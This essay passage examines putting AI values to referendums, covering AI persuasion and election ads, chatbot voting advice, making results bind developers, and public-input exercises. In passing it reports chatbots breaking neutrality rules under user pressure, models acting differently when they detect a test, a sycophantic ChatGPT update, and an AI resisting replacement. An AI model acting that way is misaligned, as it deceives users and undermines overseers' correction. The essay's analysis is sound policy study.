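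Altman's main example is an imaginary vote on immigration in 2029. The evidence for his fear of personally tailored messages is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including a large one in which factual detail accounted for most of the persuasive effect and tailoring added little. Another found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Altman's concern about a shared debate would remain even if tailored messages persuaded nobody, because voters who see different claims cannot easily check them together.

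Spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million for the midterm elections of November 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. One advertisement showed a Senate candidate, who went on to win, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists from both parties told its reporter that the advertisements were not pivotal or memorable, and one thought many were too absurd to work.

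The libertarian Cato Institute also concluded that AI disinformation had not become a direct problem, and credited voters with being "quite discerning". It offered no measurement of its own, and the persuasion experiments, which included participants who could not spot false claims, are evidence against that explanation. The researchers CNA interviewed were more cautious, saying that some foreign operations might not have come to light, that social media companies held much of the data, and that fakes could erode trust without changing a result. The Democrats won by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted, so the advertisements could have moved some votes without anyone noticing.

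An election is also an easier test for voters than a referendum on AI values would be. Most midterm voters already lean towards a party, and a fake video has to overcome that leaning. Few have a settled opinion on how a chatbot should rank honesty against privacy. In the persuasion experiments, AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

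David Altman proposes a compulsory delay after an initiative qualifies for the ballot, with organised public debate before the vote. He also wants labels on AI-generated political material and penalties for campaigns that use AI to fake a popular movement. Switzerland's slow procedure already provides the delay. Labels would be harder to enforce because they depend on digital marks that people can remove.

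### Asking a developer's chatbot about the ballot

Voters may also ask a chatbot for help. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults had used one for information about the 2026 election. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race. The number could be higher for an AI referendum, because the ballot would have no party names to guide voters.

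Chatbots' answers about voting are often right. Bode and Groome describe tests in which chatbots were 92% to 95% accurate on matters such as when, where and how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a less favourable test, in which 13.9% of answers about voting procedures were wrong or out of date, and Anthropic's Claude got about one in three wrong. Anthropic replied that the testers had partly used a version without some of its safeguards, but the testers said the ordinary version gave similar results. Chatbots are also a poor defence against fake videos. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, found that they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves.

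An accurate summary can also mislead. A reporter for Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) asked Claude about a Californian measure on campaign finance. The answer had plenty of useful information but presented the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money. Someone asking about a ballot on AI audits could similarly get an accurate answer that is mostly about cost or mostly about safety.

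On that ballot, the company supplying the answer would have a stake in the result. It could sway voters without lying or even intending any bias. A researcher in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) points out that outsiders struggle to judge what bias there is, because developers do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. OpenAI says it monitors ChatGPT to keep it politically neutral, but chatbots do not always follow their company's rules in conversation. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, all declined at first, but four then listed candidates for a user who claimed to be in a hurry. Hackenburg and colleagues add that if every campaign uses the same few AI systems, the companies behind them gain influence by deciding which positions the systems will argue for.

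David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, advises voters to ask several chatbots the same question and look into any differences. This works well for an ordinary election, where the developers' mistakes are likely to differ. It is less reliable when every developer would prefer the same result, because their chatbots might all lean that way and voters would take the agreement as confirmation.

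In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) would keep language models out of formal decisions but use them to help citizens find information and follow public debate. For a vote on AI, someone other than the developers would have to check the models' output. Before the campaign, the electoral authority could put the ballot question to the leading chatbots, publish the answers, and ask a citizens' panel to mark what the answers left out.

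## Making the result govern an AI system

After Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf plant, anyone could see whether the government obeyed, because the plant either ran or stood idle. It would be much harder to see whether a developer had obeyed a vote on AI values. Suppose voters decide that an AI system may never mislead people for their own good, even to keep a patient on a useful treatment. Many people, most of them working for the developer, would make decisions between that vote and a patient's conversation with a chatbot.

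### From the ballot to a conversation

| Step | Who has discretion | How a departure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the principle into a clause | Whoever drafts the specification | Readers can compare the clause with the ballot question |
| Ranking the clause | Whoever decides which instructions can override it | The published specification gives it a low rank |
| Training | The developer's engineers, who choose the examples and methods | Only in the model's behaviour |
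| Testing | Whoever writes the test cases and sets the pass mark | Independent testers get different results |
| Release | The developer, which adds its own instructions, filters and features | Users get different answers from the ones testers saw |
| Revision | Whoever may amend the specification or update the model | Readers compare versions, and testers repeat their tests |

A rule's authority can matter as much as its wording. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company assigns each rule a level of authority. Users and business customers can override defaults, including truthfulness, but not hard rules. If OpenAI added the voters' rule to its specification as a default, a company building a health app on the model might be able to switch it off. The ballot question would therefore have to specify a hard rule.

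Training is the hardest step for outsiders to follow. OpenAI says the models it sells do not fully follow its specification because training can lag behind a new version of the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. It adds that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. These failures can happen even when the developer acts in good faith, so a breach would not prove that it had defied the voters.

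The model also has to interpret the clause. For example, it must decide whether it is misleading to tell a frightened patient that "most people do well" when 55% do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, who must apply general rules to cases lawmakers never imagined. When several readings fit the rule and the earlier cases, a judge chooses among them on grounds such as justice or policy. But judges publish their reasons and higher courts can correct them, while most chatbot conversations are private.

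More specific clauses would leave the model less to interpret. *C3AI* (2025) reviews research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity made models fairly harmless, but specific principles steered the details of their behaviour better. If the ballot settled only broad principles, a citizens' panel could approve the specific rules added later.

Testing can catch many departures from the referendum result but cannot prove that there are none. Suppose an independent tester holds 1,000 conversations in which a misleading answer would be tempting, and the system never gives one. Its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a system that failed that often would have about a 5% chance of passing the test (0.997<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.05). If users had a million such conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 misleading answers a day. The calculation assumes that the test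 resembles real use and that the system does not behave differently when it detects a test. No system could meet a legal requirement of perfect obedience, so the law would have to set a maximum failure rate.

Developers have begun to publish such measurements. In March 2026 OpenAI released tests covering as many statements in its specification as possible, and reported that its newer models comply better than its older ones. But OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests. After a referendum, an independent body would need to write its own tests.

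### Facebook's user votes

Facebook's user votes are the closest precedent for a technology company letting the public vote on its rules. In February 2009, users protested new terms of service that seemed to give the company permanent rights over whatever they posted. Facebook withdrew the terms and promised votes on future changes. A result would bind the company only if at least 30% of active users took part.

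| Vote | Votes cast | Share of users | Votes needed to bind | Voters preferred | Facebook adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million | The new documents | The new documents |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | About 270 million | The old documents | The new documents |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | About 300 million | The old documents | The new documents |

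In the first vote, about 75% chose the new documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). The result was only advisory, but Facebook said it would adopt the documents. Facebook had written them, so it gave up nothing by following the voters. IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes researchers who had called the vote "democracy theatre" and suspected it was meant to ward off criticism.

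Facebook's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said the company would consider lowering the turnout threshold for a binding vote, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*. More than three years later, the threshold was still 30% of users. Facebook had grown from about 200 million users to a billion, so a binding result needed five times as many votes.

Facebook's last user vote began in November 2012, when the company proposed new policies that would, among other things, end users' right to vote on policy changes. More than 20,000 comments triggered a ballot, The Daily Dot reported, and voting ran for a week in December. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) gives the result as 589,141 votes for the new policies' rejection and 79,731 for their adoption, so 88% voted to keep the old documents, which included the right to vote.

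Facebook adopted the new documents the next day. In the company's announcement, *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) pointed out that less than 1% of users had voted despite emails and notices in their news feeds. He thought users' written comments had been more useful because they had led Facebook to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies.

The low turnout is a fair objection to treating the result as the will of a billion people. But the threshold was almost impossible to meet. Turnout would have had to be about 450 times higher, and Facebook allowed only seven days for voting. Only China, India and the United States had populations of at least 300 million at the time. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about both the threshold and the deadline, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends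 With a Whimper*. People also had little reason to vote if they knew that their votes would almost certainly not bind the company.

Facebook followed the voters only when they agreed with it and otherwise overruled them. Its rules allowed this and also let it abolish the voting scheme. A developer that promised a vote on its specification could do the same unless someone else controlled the voting rules.

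### A constitution written with the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, went further than Facebook had and trained a model on principles from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI.
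2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. They chose the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
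5. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same.

The researchers did not choose statements by simple majority. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

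A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50), while one with 86% in both scores about 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed roughly 85% in each group. This rule stops a majority from outvoting a minority, but it also lets a minority block a popular idea. Democracy Technologies, a news site, reports that 56% of participants wanted AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and 25% disagreed. The statement would have won a referendum comfortably, but it was left out of the constitution.

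Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 ideas, so the researchers set the cut-off at the public's top 95, because they thought a text of similar length was more likely to train successfully. They also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", since the model had no means of reporting anything. A developer could give a similar technical reason for dropping an approved clause it disliked, and voters would struggle to tell whether the reason was genuine. Huang and colleagues published their data and described these choices, so outsiders could at least check them.

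The final public constitution had 75 principles, according to Democracy Technologies. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
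|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Asked whether the moon landing was fake | Explained the evidence that it was real | Refused to answer |

The two models were equally capable, and people who chatted with them saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. Public input therefore did not make the model worse. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

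Anthropic never released the experimental model. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it did release. Chalkidis thinks this was the clause on disability in the constitution for Claude 3. Nothing required Anthropic to adopt that clause, or to keep it when the company later replaced its constitution.

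### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans which risks from AI worried them most, and OpenAI agreed to consider the results. Among the most popular answers were that people might rely too much on systems they do not understand and that AI should be sufficiently regulated. In its response, OpenAI promised to explore public input but, as Democracy Technologies notes, listed no specific steps.

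OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more ambitious exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of several questions on which people might disagree, and explained their choices. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the specification, which the participants had not read, then compared the two rankings.

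People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the specification, because it depends on how the model interpreted the text. OpenAI had also trained the model on data about human preferences, so it may have favoured answers people like, whatever the specification said.

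Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company revised its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political messages and erotica. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

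OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping a veto. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a political message written for one kind of voter may look harmless on its own. A company can see the danger of someone producing millions of such messages. Voters in a referendum could hear that argument during the campaign and weigh the risk themselves. The survey's participants had no such debate, so OpenAI's reviewers did this for them.

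OpenAI still decides what the specification says. It wrote in 2026 that any employee can propose changes and a broad group of staff approves them. In August 2026 it revised the text again, adding guidance on relationships between chatbots and teenagers and how to handle false premises. The announcement in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention a public vote or survey.

### How much power the public had

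Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process.

| Level | What the public process does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | Most AI specifications |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which decides | Collective Constitutional AI; OpenAI's survey |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | None of these exercises |
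| L3 | Makes a binding decision | None of these exercises |
| L4 | Also starts automatically when a set condition arises | Meta's Oversight Board, on individual posts |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | None of these exercises |

They rate Collective Constitutional AI as arguably L1. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. OpenAI's survey came out after their paper, but it fits L1 because the company kept the final decision. For the survey to reach L2, participants would also have had to produce actual rules, but they ranked sample answers and OpenAI was left to write the rules.

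Facebook's scheme was close to L4 on paper, because enough comments triggered a vote and enough votes made the result binding. No vote ever drew enough voters to be binding, so in practice the scheme stayed at L1.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, later let an Oversight Board of outside experts make binding rulings on its decisions to remove individual posts. The board can only advise on general policy, and Meta did not design it to represent the public. The board shows that a technology company can accept binding outside decisions, but a vote on AI values would require the public to control general policy and the company to handle individual cases.

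Even L3 has an exception for decisions that are technically or legally impossible. If the developer decides what is impossible, the exception gives it a veto. Bachmann and colleagues warn that technical arguments can override public input. An independent engineer or court would have to rule on any claim that a decision is impossible and publish the reasons.

### Four ways to make a result bind

A referendum result binds a developer only if a separate mechanism makes it binding. The main mechanisms differ in who enforces them and whom they can bind.

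| Means | Who enforces it | Foreign developers | Openly released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's promise | Mainly customers, staff and the press | Only those that make the promise | No control over copies |
| A licence condition | A regulator that can refuse permission | Those that want to operate or sell in the country | Can stop a release, but not recall one |
| A statute | Regulators and courts | Those that sell in the country | Can punish companies that release or use them unlawfully |
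| A treaty | Governments, through their own laws | Those based in countries that join | Could stop releases in all member countries |

**A promise** is the quickest method, and a developer can apply it to users everywhere. Ovadya and colleagues distinguish a company's commitment to a decision from its ability to bind itself, technically or legally. A chief executive can commit the company in an interview, but a successor can change course unless the promise is in a contract or the company's charter. Regulators can sometimes punish a company that breaks a public promise for deceiving customers. That would not have helped Facebook's users, because its promise always included the 30% threshold.

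**A licence condition** lets a regulator act before release. A country could require a licence for the most capable systems and refuse one until independent tests showed that the system followed the rule voters had approved. The regulator would need skilled staff, and developers would press it to approve models quickly. The regulator could also refuse permission to publish a model's weights, since nobody can fully control a model after its weights are published.

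**A statute** is the most direct route for voters, who can pass one themselves in places such as California. It can also reach companies abroad. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the Union, and its bans on certain uses apply to open-source systems too. In the United States, a law about what a chatbot may say could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Caputo cites one legal scholar who argues that this protection does not cover AI output, but American courts may disagree.

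A single country can restrict an AI service within its borders, but this does not always keep people there from using the model. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it made changes that satisfied the authority. In January 2025 the same authority acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so Italians could still download the model and run it themselves.

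**A treaty** could cover developers that sell nothing in the country that voted. It would take years to negotiate, and other governments would have to accept a principle that their own citizens had not chosen. Some might refuse to join, as India, Pakistan and Israel did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors would also have to examine how models behave, which is harder than checking whether a reactor is running.

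A country acting alone could pass a statute that states the voted rule and requires a licence for the most capable systems. Ovadya and colleagues argue against leaving everything to governments, because companies know their own systems better, can act faster and operate across borders. These are good reasons for developers to hold their own public exercises as well, but weak reasons to rely on those exercises alone, since the developer has kept the final say in every attempt so far to let the public shape a specification.

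### Public reports after release

Some breaches appear only after millions of people start using a system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them, supported conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem and that users exposed it by posting examples on social media.

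They want a permanent system to replace this accidental one. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience, and an administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and act on them. Their model is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which one report proves little but an unusual number leads to an investigation. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outside body.

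After a referendum, an outside body would be best placed to check whether the AI system follows the result, because the developer has an interest in finding that it has complied. The electoral authority could publish the voted rule with a form for reporting breaches. If reports about one rule rose sharply, the regulator could order new tests and, if necessary, make the developer return to an earlier version of the system.

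Reports would work better for some rules than others. A user can easily tell when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, but a user it has misled will not know there is anything to report. Dai and colleagues also point out that social media favours funny or shocking failures over subtle ones, and that posts cannot show how common a problem is without data on overall use. A formal system could have similar gaps, and opponents of a rule could flood it with false reports, so the regulator would still need to run its own tests.

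### Voting again, and values that could not change

Voters will sometimes choose badly, or choose well for systems that developers later replace. If they can vote again, they can correct a mistake at the next ballot. Swiss voters rejected one electronic identity law and accepted a different one four and a half years later. A chatbot rule that made medical advice useless could likewise go back to voters.

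The rule should not be too easy to change, however, or the developer could drop it once public attention moved on. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision could bind for a fixed period, such as two years, or until a model passes a particular test. During that time the developer could ask for an emergency exception, but someone else would have to grant it. At the end, voters or legislators would renew the rule, amend it or let it lapse.

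For an open model, the first vote matters more than later ones, because later votes could not change existing copies. Those copies would keep the old values for as long as people used them.

Some of the LessWrong commenters had in mind a single, permanent system, which voters could not revisit. A bare majority, like the one that passed the Swiss identity law, would be a poor basis for a decision that binds everyone who will ever live, most of whom could not vote on it.

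Voters could try to avoid that choice by deciding that the system must let people correct it. But whoever controls the corrections could use them to seize power or undo the protection of minorities, so some permanent limits may be worth having. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the principle of democracy or the protection of human dignity, while leaving almost everything else open to change. Germans could still replace the whole constitution, but people might not be able to replace an AI system powerful enough to resist them. Voters would therefore need much stronger reasons to make any of its values permanent.
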